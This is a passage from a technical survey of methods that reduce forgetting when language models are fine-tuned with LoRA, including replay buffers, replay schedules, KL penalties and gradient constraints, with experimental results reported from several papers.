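| 0 | (3, 1) | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | −0.50 | 0 |

With λ = 1, replay lowers the old loss by an extra 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5, which cancels the increase caused by training on the new task. The model learns the new task, but half as fast. With λ = 2, the old loss falls, but the model makes no progress on the new task in this step.

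Training recomputes g₀ at the current parameters at every step. If the model has fully learned the old data, g₀ starts close to zero and replay has almost no effect at first. As the new task moves the model away from its starting point, g₀ grows and replay pushes back harder. EWC's penalty also grows with distance, but it relies on curvature measured only once, before training on the new task.

The argument can fail if the steps are too large, because it ignores curvature. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 20 in every direction. The step with λ = 2 has a squared length of 0.1, so curvature adds ½ × 20 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the old loss, and the predicted fall of 0.5 becomes a rise of 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.02, the old loss would instead fall by 0.06. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that if λ is large enough to outweigh the conflict between the gradients, the old loss will fall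 whenever the learning rate is below a limit set by the curvature. Their proof is for a single step with fixed scaling of the gradients, so it doesn't cover AdamW, which changes its scaling during training and carries momentum over from earlier steps.

Replay can also fail if the buffer doesn't represent the old data. If the buffer's gradient is g_R instead of g₀, replay lowers the old loss by ηλ g₀·g_R. In the example, a buffer with g_R = (1, 1) gives g₀·g_R = −1, so replay with λ = 1 would raise the true old loss by another 0.1.

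### How much old data is enough

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed GeRe) tested different buffer sizes in *When Less is More*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with rank-8 LoRA on eight language-understanding datasets, then on GSM8K, then on programming instructions, with one pass through each. The buffer held between 0% and 20% of every earlier dataset. They repeated the sequence with the frozen weights stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits, since developers often compress models to save memory.

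Even a 0.1% buffer raised accuracy on the language tasks, measured after mathematics training, from 45% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues recommend buffers of 1% to 2% for language understanding and 5% to 10% for mathematics and code, with up to 20% in some cases. The advice on code should be treated with caution because code came last in the sequence, so no later task could make the model forget it. Any benefit there must come from the model learning code better or keeping its other skills.

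These percentages are shares of the old data, and the share of old examples in the training mixture can be very different. The usual collection of the eight language datasets has about 170,000 questions, and GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so a 1% buffer would supply about 1,700 old examples, or nearly a fifth of the mixture. Replay also served as further training on the old tasks. With a 20% buffer, the 16-bit model ended with 77.9% on the language tasks, up from 74.4% just after it was trained on them.

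The effect of precision is less clear. Without replay, the 16-bit model forgot the most, losing about 30 points on the language tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compressed models need less replay, but recommend larger buffers for them in mathematics. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between precisions may be partly due to chance.

*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) varied buffer size and replay rate separately while training T5 with LoRA on 15 classification tasks of 1,000 examples each. With randomly chosen examples, increasing the buffer from 150 to 1,500 raised final accuracy from 71.5% to 73.0%. Replaying one old example for every two new ones, instead of one for every sixteen, raised it from 66.6% to 73.4%. On these tasks, frequent replay from a small buffer mattered more than a large buffer.

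Larger buffers also brought diminishing returns in *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports average retention of 68.7% with 512 stored examples, 75.9% with 2,048 and 76.8% with 4,096. Another table in the paper gives 62.1%, 78.9% and 80.3% for what seems to be the same test, so only the pattern of diminishing returns is reliable. Ma and colleagues likewise found that most of the benefit on a Mistral model came from the first 5% of old examples.

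In theory, more replay can be harmful. In the simplified model of *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026), if parameters far outnumber examples, the error on old tasks first falls and then rises as replay increases. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that replaying all the old data doesn't always prevent forgetting, and that learning the tasks with the clearest patterns first can help.

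### Which examples to replay

Random selection may waste space on examples that the model would remember anyway. SuRe instead stores the most surprising examples from each task, those with the highest average loss per token. Hazard and colleagues argue that these examples are harder to learn and easier to forget, and that their larger gradients make them more useful in training.

On the 15-task sequence, SuRe ended with an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling. On a four-task sequence, the gain was only 0.3 points. The reservoir baseline also lacked SuRe's equal quota for each task. In a fairer comparison, with equal quotas, 300 stored examples and one old example for every four new ones, SuRe scored 73.0% and random selection 72.3%. SuRe's advantage grew to 1.7 points when replay was rarest, but it scored slightly lower than random selection when only 150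 examples were stored.

Hazard and colleagues also kept a second, "slow" adapter, which they never trained directly. After each step, they moved it a small fraction of the way towards the trained adapter, which averaged out short-lived changes. This raised scores on the 15 tasks from 69.1% to 72.5% with reservoir sampling and from 72.1% to 75.1% with SuRe. Both gains were at least as large as the gain from replacing reservoir sampling with SuRe.

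High loss also doesn't always mean that an example is useful, since mislabelled or garbled text is surprising too. Measuring surprise on the answer alone reduced SuRe's accuracy to 61.2%, probably because the buffer filled with a few unusual labels. Two earlier studies that Hazard and colleagues cite found that surprise-based selection did worse than reservoir sampling.

Maximally interfered retrieval replays the buffered examples whose loss the next update would raise most. An update on the new task, with gradient g₁ and learning rate η, changes the loss on a stored example with gradient gᵢ by about −η gᵢ·g₁, so the method favours examples whose gradients most oppose g₁. This targets forgetting more directly than selecting examples by surprise, but it requires extra computation for every batch.

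### When to replay

Several replay schedules use ideas from research on human memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and after each review they can wait longer before the next.

MSSR gives every stored example a memory strength m between 0 and 1. The strength decays during training, faster for examples with a high loss, and returns to 1 when the example is replayed. Each replay slows later decay. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to m^−ζ, where ζ controls how strongly replay favours examples with low strength. With ζ = 1, an example with a strength of 0.3 is three times as likely to be replayed as one with a strength of 0.9. The gaps between rounds of replay widen as training continues.

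Lu and colleagues compared MSSR with replay at fixed intervals, both with LoRA. On a sequence of three tasks, MSSR raised the average score by 1.4 to 1.7 points across three models. On eleven tasks, the average gain was 3.3 to 4.4 points, and on Qwen2.5-7B, the score on school science questions rose from 43.2% to 56.9%. Training with MSSR took 5% longer. The results tables have no error bars, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

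*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules replay by the total size of the updates to the LoRA weights rather than by the number of training steps, because some steps change the model much more than others. The total over the first 24 steps of a task counts as one "day", and replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on. If the first 24 updates add up to 1.2, the day-7 replay happens when the total reaches 8.4. In one experiment, reaching day 7 took between about 140 and 180 steps, depending on the task.

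With Qwen3-0.6B, FOREVER's average score over three benchmarks was 61.5%, compared with 54.8% for fixed-interval replay. The schedule accounts for only part of this gain, because FOREVER also penalises movement away from the weights saved after the previous task. Feng and colleagues compared schedules on one task order, with the penalty and the total amount of replay unchanged:

| Days on which replay happens | Final average | Backward transfer |
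|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Gaps that shrink over time | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Widening the gaps between replays scored 1.6 points higher than keeping them equal, but intervals taken from human memory research did no better than doubling the gap each time. Without the penalty, FOREVER's score fell to 39.9%, so the penalty mattered at least as much as the schedule. Ma and colleagues also found that when replay came late, loss on old data rose during training, even when final accuracy was about the same.

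Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, schedule each example separately, as flashcard software does. A text that the model predicts well returns after longer and longer gaps, and one that it predicts badly returns at the next step. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on recent text, with old text taking up to 20% of each batch:

| | Hard reasoning tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
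| Before training | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| No replay | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Uniform replay | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Scheduled replay | 52.6 | 76.7 |

Uniform replay did far worse than no replay. This would be a serious warning if it held up, but Atreya and colleagues trained only one model per method and did not test an explanation for the result. Their scheduler also gives unused places to new examples, so the two replay runs may not have used the same amount of old data. In a smaller model, scheduled replay kept old knowledge well at a 20% share (49.6% accuracy) but not at 5% or 35% (about 23.5% each), which suggests unstable training.

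### Replay in a reasoning adapter

Replay can also protect a skill that an adapter has just learned. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-9B-Base's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. A "drilled" adapter was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another was trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both models then solved about 95% of the test problems when made to reason before answering.

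The difference appeared only when Sheikh trained the same adapters further. After one pass through a set of everyday instructions, the drilled model fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other model lost nothing. A third adapter, which saw the same 579 problems as often but with a new solution each time, also lost nothing. Repeating the same texts had therefore made the drilled model's reasoning easier to damage with further training.

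Sheikh then replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) with solutions from the drilled model's earlier training. The two harsher stages are stress tests that use three times the original learning rate.

| Later training | Points lost without replay | Points lost with replay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 60 updates, original rate | 13.1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| Instructions, 20 updates, triple rate | 36.1 | 3.8 | 89% |
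| Puzzles with bare answers, 20 updates, triple rate | 72.9 | 39.6 | 46% |

The first row shows how much more the drilled model lost than the one that saw each solution once, and the other rows show how far its score fell from the start. In the mild stage, the remaining loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the stress tests, replay greatly reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Replaying only 40 old solutions saved most of the accuracy in the first of them.

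Both stress tests used the same learning rate, so large steps can't explain why replay worked so much less well on the puzzles. A more likely reason is that the puzzles reward answering without reasoning, so their gradients oppose the old skill more strongly. The first-order argument implies that a stronger conflict needs a larger λ, but Sheikh kept the replay share at 6.25% throughout. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because without replay, the drilled model's extra loss in the instruction stress test varied from 12.6 to 61.1 points across repeats of the experiment.

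Afterwards, five updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap that the instruction stress test had opened. Without any replay, merging the drilled adapter into the base weights and starting a new one also prevented the loss during the single pass through the instructions, but it didn't fully protect the model in the stress test.

### What a buffer leaves unprotected

A model can memorise a small buffer instead of keeping the ability that the examples represent. If training uses 50,000 new examples and old ones make up 10% of the total, the model sees each example in a buffer of 500 about 11 times. Once the model has memorised those examples, their loss and gradient are close to zero, and replay no longer counteracts worsening performance on other old examples.

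*In-Cell Learning* (2026), which describes a way to add facts to a compressed model without changing the compressed file, reports an extreme case. When training reused the same buffer of Wikipedia text in every pass, perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text rose from 24.6 to 172. In a separate comparison over 24 passes, a fixed buffer did much more damage than no replay. Drawing fresh text for every pass avoided the problem but requires a large supply of old data.

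Even replaying fresh text prevented forgetting only on similar text. In one version of the method, perplexity on Wikipedia text began and ended at 11.7. On LAMBADA, a test made from passages of novels, it rose from 28.7 to 42.3, an increase that testing only on Wikipedia would have missed.

For the same reason, replaying earlier fine-tuning tasks does not necessarily protect the base model's other skills. With replay, the chat models in the TRACE experiments retained what they had learned from earlier tasks but did very badly on GSM8K. In Lu and colleagues' three-task experiments, fixed replay of earlier tasks raised MMLU scores by only 0.3 to 0.9 points compared with no replay.

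Replay can also make some old answers worse. Ma and colleagues trained a Mistral model to extract structured information, then tested it on questions it had answered correctly before. Replay raised accuracy on one set of 23 questions from 72.8% to 94.6%, but lowered the average on two other sets of 60 from 97.9% to 75.2%. Many of the failed answers had the right content in a different form.

Storage space is rarely an obstacle, since 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each take about 2 megabytes, but a developer may not have the right to keep the examples. Atreya and colleagues note that buffers must respect retention limits and deletion requests, which matters for medical records or customers' messages. Deleting an example from the buffer also doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten it. Generating synthetic examples avoids storing the originals, but *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*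 (2026) warns that their quality can drift and that they may contain invented material.

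## Replay without the original data, and penalties on outputs

Replay needs old examples, but most open-weight models come without their training data. Riemer and colleagues explain that the data is often proprietary, that companies are reluctant to share work they paid annotators to do, and that publishing it could cause licensing and privacy problems. Developers who want to protect such a model's general abilities therefore need a substitute. Proxy replay uses public text that resembles the original data, and self-generated replay uses text sampled from the model itself. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions can use either kind of text, or just the text of the new task.

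Choosing proxy data usually involves some guesswork. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes LoRA training that combined 4,500 newly generated examples with 500 from a public set of Stack Exchange answers in each round. The researchers chose that set because it was older than the base model, which had therefore probably trained on it, but they didn't measure whether including it helped. When Abonizio and colleagues mixed English web text into the smaller training set in the Brazilian clinical study, they recovered a third of the IFEval points lost in full fine-tuning.

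### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the base model gives token c the probability p(c) and the adapted model gives it q(c), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. KL(p‖q) is then 0.097. The order matters, because KL(q‖p) is 0.109.

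A KL penalty averages this quantity over the positions in some text and adds it to the new task's loss:

L_new(θ) + λKL

LoRA suits this penalty well because switching the adapter off gives the base model's predictions. Training therefore needs an extra forward pass but no second copy of the model in memory.

For small parameter changes, the KL penalty resembles a weight penalty. The divergence has its minimum, zero, where the adapted model equals the base model, so a small change Δ raises it by approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC approximates the same quantity but keeps only the diagonal of F and computes that diagonal once, before training. The KL penalty accounts for how parameter changes combine, including the cross term between LoRA's two matrices, and uses the model's actual predictions at every step.

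The two penalties differ more as the parameters change more. For example, a model that chooses between two equally likely tokens might have one parameter, the log-odds of the first token, with Fisher information F = 0.25. Raising the parameter by 0.4 gives a KL divergence of 0.0199, and the Fisher approximation gives 0.0200. Raising it by 4 gives a KL divergence of 1.3, but the approximation gives 2.0.

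### Why the source of the text matters

If the replay text comes from the base model itself, ordinary next-token training has the same effect on average as a KL penalty. For a text x sampled from the base model, the adapted model's expected loss is

E[−ln q(x)] = E[−ln p(x)] + KL(p‖q)

The first term on the right depends only on the frozen base model, so the gradient comes entirely from the KL term.

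Marek and colleagues, who give this derivation, note that the two methods still differ in how noisy their gradients are. At the start of training, the adapted model has the same probabilities as the base model (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), so the KL gradient is exactly zero, but next-token training raises the score of the sampled token and lowers the other two. These changes cancel out over many samples, but not within a small batch.

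With proxy text, the two methods differ even on average. Suppose that in public web text the same three tokens appear 30%, 10% and 60% of the time. Next-token training on that text immediately starts raising the third token's probability, although the model hasn't forgotten anything. A KL penalty on the same text still has zero gradient, because the model's predictions haven't changed.

Thede and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own proxy replay with Qwen3.5. The loss on replayed text can fall because the model is learning that text rather than returning to its earlier behaviour. They suggest this may be why loss on the proxy text was a less reliable guide to performance on general tasks for that model. They didn't use a KL penalty because it requires storing or recomputing the base model's probabilities for every replayed token.

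### Web text compared with a KL penalty

Riemer and colleagues ran the largest test of these methods with LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five tasks: simplifying text, replying to someone in an emotional situation, guessing the question behind a long answer, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each run used 1,000 training examples from one task and a rank-32 adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model. They repeated every setting seven times.

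For replay, they added passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and trained on them with the ordinary next-token loss. They measured the KL penalty on the new task's text, so it needed no old data. The table shows losses on the six general benchmarks and gains in similarity to reference answers, averaged over the four models and five tasks. Similarity is scored on a 100-point scale, and the models scored about 81 before training.

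| Web passages per task example | KL strength λ | Points lost | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

With λ = 0.01, the KL penalty reduced general abilities by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.4 for replay, but the models also learned less, gaining 1.8 points instead of 2.4. The weaker penalty led to slightly more learning than replay and more forgetting. Linear interpolation between the two penalties gives a loss of about 6 points for a gain of 2.4, close to the result for replay. The stronger penalty may therefore have retained more mainly because it shifted the balance from learning to retention, not because penalties work better than replay.

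Combining the two methods gave a better trade-off. With equal amounts of web text and task examples and λ = 0.001, the models lost 2.8 points and learned as much as they did with plain LoRA. The tables have no error bars, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points in learning may be due to chance.

Adding more web text had little further effect. Three passages per task example reduced the loss from 5.4 to 4.6 points, and seven reduced it to 4.9. Even one passage per example roughly doubles the computation.

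Larger models forgot more. With plain LoRA, the drop in the average score on the general benchmarks rose steadily with model size, from 9.3 points (19% of the original score) for the smallest model to 20.9 points (31%) for the largest. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning. Replay reduced the drop at every size, but larger models still lost more, from 2.2 points for the smallest to 8.5 for the largest. With a penalty of 0.01, the drop no longer grew with model size.

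This appears to conflict with Marek and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less when pretraining loss is equal. The training settings may partly explain the conflict. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate and rank in preliminary runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, then used them at every size. The learning rate may have been too high for the two largest models.

A penalty measured on headlines and simplified articles can also protect programming or general knowledge. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that the KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets. The theoretical argument is stronger for a penalty measured on text from earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives an approximate upper limit on how much an earlier task's loss can rise, based on the KL divergence measured on that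 task's own prompts. A model could keep its predictions on the new task's text and still change them elsewhere. With λ = 0.01, any such changes did little harm to the average score across the six benchmarks, but one benchmark could have fallen while another rose.

### Replay text written by the model

Marek and colleagues measured their penalty on old or similar text instead. In their simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. They then froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it, and mixed them into training. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

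Marek and colleagues also pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. A KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether they measured it on real pretraining text or on text the model had generated. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. LoRA did poorly in the same experiment, and they conclude from this that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less, and that retention depends on whether the training loss includes old data.

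In the experiments with English and Spanish, replaying old text in the training batches also let the model train at a high learning rate without most of the forgetting that such a rate normally causes.

Self-generated replay is harder with instruction-tuned models. Developers usually train them only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so they may be unable to write realistic user requests. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and the model then wrote text like its pretraining data. The first three samples began as a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

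They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a set of commonsense questions. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they substituted data from another model, OLMo 3. A KL penalty on either the substitute or the self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting. But next-token training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced the model to learn an entirely new kind of data, as in the three-token example.

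### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, researchers trained instruction-tuned models on public text with the ordinary next-token loss. This removed about two-thirds of the forgetting in one study and made it worse in the other. No experiment has varied the differences between the studies one at a time, so any explanation of the conflicting results is uncertain.

The amount of training is one plausible cause. In Riemer and colleagues' runs with equal replay, one pass through the data included at most about 512,000 tokens of web text. Marek and colleagues trained on 200 times as many task examples, continuing until the loss on unseen Verilog began to rise. A longer run gives a model more time to adapt to the substitute text. The Llama experiment also used full fine-tuning, which can learn more of that text's details than a small adapter can.

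The tests also measured different abilities. Riemer and colleagues' benchmarks include following instructions and writing programs, and their models were trained on tasks with short, stylised answers. Ordinary web text may have been enough to stop the models from using that style on other tasks. The Llama tests were all multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, where a change of style matters less. The small Llama model's limited capacity may also have contributed.

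Both studies found that a KL penalty helps, but their penalties work differently. A penalty on the new task's text directly opposes learning, because the model can't learn new answers without changing its predictions on that text. This fits the drop in learning that Riemer and colleagues found at λ = 0.01. A penalty on old text conflicts with learning only if the old and new text overlap or the model lacks capacity.

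The researchers also disagree about self-generated text. Riemer and colleagues found that their samples weren't varied enough to help much, but they give no figures and don't explain how they prompted the model. Repeated requests for sample text could easily have produced similar answers, whereas an empty prompt can lead to any kind of document. Marek and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence that their samples were varied, namely that they worked as well as the substitute data under a KL penalty. They didn't test whether samples that look like web pages and programs also protect the ability to follow instructions.

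### Choosing what the model should rehearse

A developer can also ask the model to generate examples of particular tasks. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) calls a list of such tasks a "Task Bank". Each entry has a name, a description and sometimes a few worked examples. Before fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model writes new questions and answers for these tasks, and the developer mixes them with the new training data.

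Their bank contained MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages). To see whether the protection extended beyond it, they tested the models on four other tasks: ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems). The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on the Chinese stance-classification task C-STANCE, averaged over five runs.

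| Replay | C-STANCE accuracy | Average change on the four outside tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | −4.3 |
| One task from the bank | 80.2 | −4.0 |
| Stored examples of all four tasks | 80.3 | +0.9 |
| Generated examples of all four tasks | 80.3 | +1.1 |

Generated examples worked as well as stored ones, and neither reduced learning. The variety of replayed tasks seems to have mattered, since replaying a single task gave almost no protection against forgetting the others.

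An experiment in which the models learned medical questions also supports this. Cho and colleagues compared two half-banks with the full bank at three model sizes. With the full bank, the models still correctly answered between 88.7% and 96.0% of the outside questions they had answered correctly before, which was 3.0 to 4.4 points higher than with the better half-bank.

However, the outside tasks were fairly similar to those in the bank. SVAMP and GSM8K both consist of arithmetic word problems, and the other three outside tasks involve choosing an answer from a list. The results don't show that rehearsing these four tasks would protect translation or long-form writing. The experiments also appear to have used full fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about LoRA.

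Cho and colleagues then tested whether a model could help choose the tasks. When Qwen3-4B picked two of the four after seeing information about the new task, it retained 95.7% of its correct answers on the outside tasks, compared with 92.9% for a random choice. Smaller models did no better than random choice. In a single trial, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used a bank that included model-proposed tasks. Its SVAMP score fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, and it also got worse at the medical task it was learning. Part of the SVAMP drop came from a change in format, as answers without a readable final number rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. The trial had no comparison run with the original bank, so the new tasks may not have caused the failure.

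Replay reduced learning when it replaced new examples. In a two-run test with 256 training examples, replacing 59 of them with questions answered by the model reduced the largest drop on an outside task from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.2 points to 0.5. With stored answers instead, the largest drop was 0.9 points and the gain was 1.0.

### Leaving the correct token out of the penalty

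A KL penalty on the new task's text discourages the model from raising the probability of the correct token, which is the purpose of the training. In *Mask the Target*, Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose removing that token from both models' predictions at each position, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and computing the KL divergence between the results.

Suppose the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and two alternatives 0.6 and 0.3. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ordinary KL divergence is 0.79, but the masked version is zero because the first alternative is still twice as likely as the second. If the final probabilities were 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 instead, the masked divergence would be 0.62, because the second alternative would now be five times as likely as the first.

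Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematical reasoning and a 7-billion-parameter one on medical articles, using rank-64 adapters and λ = 1. They measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA.

| Model and training | Target perplexity before | Target perplexity after | Change on Wikipedia | Change on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
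| 0.5B, LoRA | 3.21 | 3.05 | +37% | +42% |
| 0.5B, LoRA with masked KL | 3.21 | 2.87 | +4% | +2% |
| 7B, LoRA | 7.18 | 6.43 | +18% | +33% |
| 7B, LoRA with masked KL | 7.18 | 6.55 | −2% | −0.5% |

The penalty prevented almost all the forgetting at both sizes. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's IFEval score fell by 0.4 points instead of 5.2. The larger model learned slightly less with the penalty, while the smaller one learned more, probably because the penalty reduced overfitting to its 3,000 examples. With the penalty, each training step of the 7-billion-parameter model took 18% longer and used 10% more memory.

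Because the penalty depends only on the model's outputs, it can be used with other kinds of adapter. Results were similar with DoRA and two other variants. PiSSA did far more damage, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by 136% without the penalty and 47% with it. With AdaLoRA, which removes less useful parts of the adapter during training, the model failed to learn the task and the penalty barely helped.

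The contribution of the masking itself is less clear. In a direct comparison on the smaller model, the ordinary KL penalty prevented 85% of the rise on Wikipedia text and 94% on LAMBADA, only slightly less than the masked version's 88% and 95%. In another comparison, where Xu and colleagues tuned the strength of the ordinary penalty, it prevented only 73% and 71%. Tuning should not have made it worse, and the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The model also learned as much with the ordinary penalty as with the masked one, so the conflict with learning did no visible harm in this experiment.

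By contrast, an ordinary KL penalty with λ = 0.1 cut learning by about 70% in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. The order of the two models in the formula may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues put the base model first, and Riemer and colleagues put the adapted model first. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.0001 to 0.7 and scales the others down in proportion, the divergence is 1.2 with the base model first and 5.8 with the adapted model first. Putting the adapted model first therefore gives a much larger penalty for learning tokens that were very unlikely under the base model, which are often the ones a new task requires. A value of λ that works well in one paper may be far too strong or too weak in another.

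Other methods did much worse in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but some were at a disadvantage. EWC prevented only about a quarter of the rise in perplexity. The researchers estimated its Fisher values from the new mathematical data, so it protected the parameters that mattered for the new task, not necessarily those that mattered for old abilities.

### Replay in a released model

In *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), Drayson describes a large-scale use of LoRA with replay. Jupiter-N is a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Super, adapted for the Welsh language, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Nvidia published Nemotron's training data, so Drayson could combine original examples with ones the model had generated.

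The training mixture included 15,000 original instruction-following conversations, about 8,200 new answers by Nemotron to public chat prompts, and about 2,100 of its longer reasoning traces. These made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal-task examples were much longer. Drayson trained a rank-16 adapter on the whole mixture once.

| Test | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
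|---|---|---|
| Welsh school science questions | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh version of MMLU | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| IFEval, without reasoning | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 93.6 | 94.0 |

The adapted model improved on its new tasks and did not get worse at mathematics or instruction following. The Welsh science test has only 50 questions, so the 18-point gain is nine more correct answers.

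There was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so the good retention may be due as much to the low learning rate or the small adapter. Trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron gave mixed results. The IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without self-generated replay and to 88.2 with it. Replay didn't help on GSM8K, where the score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without it and to 81.1 with it. Drayson changed other training settings between these runs, so even the smaller drop on IFEval may not be due to replay.

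Developers can also try to restore lost behaviour after fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the company Thinking Machines first trains a model on new material, then trains it further with the earlier version as its teacher. The aim is to recover the old behaviour while keeping the new knowledge. This method uses the base model's predictions much as a KL penalty does, but in a separate stage of training.

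## Whether limiting change limits forgetting

Weight penalties, protected directions and feature penalties are all based on the assumption that a model that changes less will forget less. But a small change might destroy an old ability that a larger one would leave intact. Replay doesn't depend on this assumption, because it allows any change to the adapter that keeps the loss on old examples low.

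Ma and colleagues tested the assumption that limiting change limits forgetting in about 900 LoRA runs, and gave a theory of how it can fail. They concentrated on gradient constraints, which block updates that would raise the loss on a sample of old examples. These constraints use the same kind of data as replay, but only to determine which update directions to block.

### What a constraint controls

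The method computes the gradient h of the loss on the sample, called the probe. If a proposed update v would raise that loss, so that h·v is positive, the method removes the part of v that lies along h:

u = v − (h·v/‖h‖²)h

For example, if h = (1, 0) and v = (0.3, 0.2), then u = (0, 0.2). The method may reuse the same h for several updates to save computation.

Let L be the loss on all the old data that matters, Q the loss on the probe, and ∇L and ∇Q their gradients at the current weights. Each update then changes L by exactly

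h·u + (∇L − ∇Q)·u + (∇Q − h)·u + r

| Term | Name | Source |
|---|---|---|
| h·u | Cached constraint | The direction that the method blocks |
| (∇L − ∇Q)·u | Probe mismatch | The probe is only a sample of the old data |
| (∇Q − h)·u | Staleness | The weights have moved since the method saved h |
| r | Finite-step remainder | Curvature, which a gradient ignores |

The constraint keeps the first term at or below zero. The other three can be positive at every step, and they add up over the run.

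For example, suppose a model has two weights and the old loss is half the sum of their squares. The probe covers all the old data, so there is no mismatch. The model starts at (1, 0), where the gradient is also (1, 0), and the method keeps this gradient for eight updates. Without the constraint, each new-task update would move the weights partly along (1, 0) and partly along (0, 1). The constraint removes the first part, which leaves a step of (0, 0.2).

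| Updates | Weights | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| 4 | (1, 0.8) | 0.82 |
| 8 | (1, 1.6) | 1.78 |

The old loss more than triples even though every update satisfies the constraint exactly. The stale gradient accounts for 1.12 of the 1.28 increase, and the remainder accounts for the other 0.16. Recomputing the gradient before every update would remove the staleness, but curvature would still raise the loss by 4% per step, to 0.68 after eight steps. Ma and colleagues also describe a version in which the model chooses between two answers. Along the same path, the correct answer's lead falls from 0.5 to −0.78, so the model switches to the wrong answer.

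### The same failure in a language model

To see whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to label the sentiment of film reviews with a code letter, A or B. They trained it on 2,048 reviews in 128 updates, using rank-16 QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a base model stored at about 4 bits per weight. They measured forgetting on 23 questions that the model had answered correctly before this training. Seventeen involved copying a value in a set format, and the other six involved translations or facts.

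The table shows averages over eight random seeds. The loss terms come from 12 other old examples that the model never trained on. The constraints acted on the actual change in the adapter's weights.

| Method | Cached constraint | Mismatch | Staleness | Remainder | Total change in loss | Old answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | +0.42 | −0.04 | +0.84 | +0.33 | +1.56 | 3.3% |
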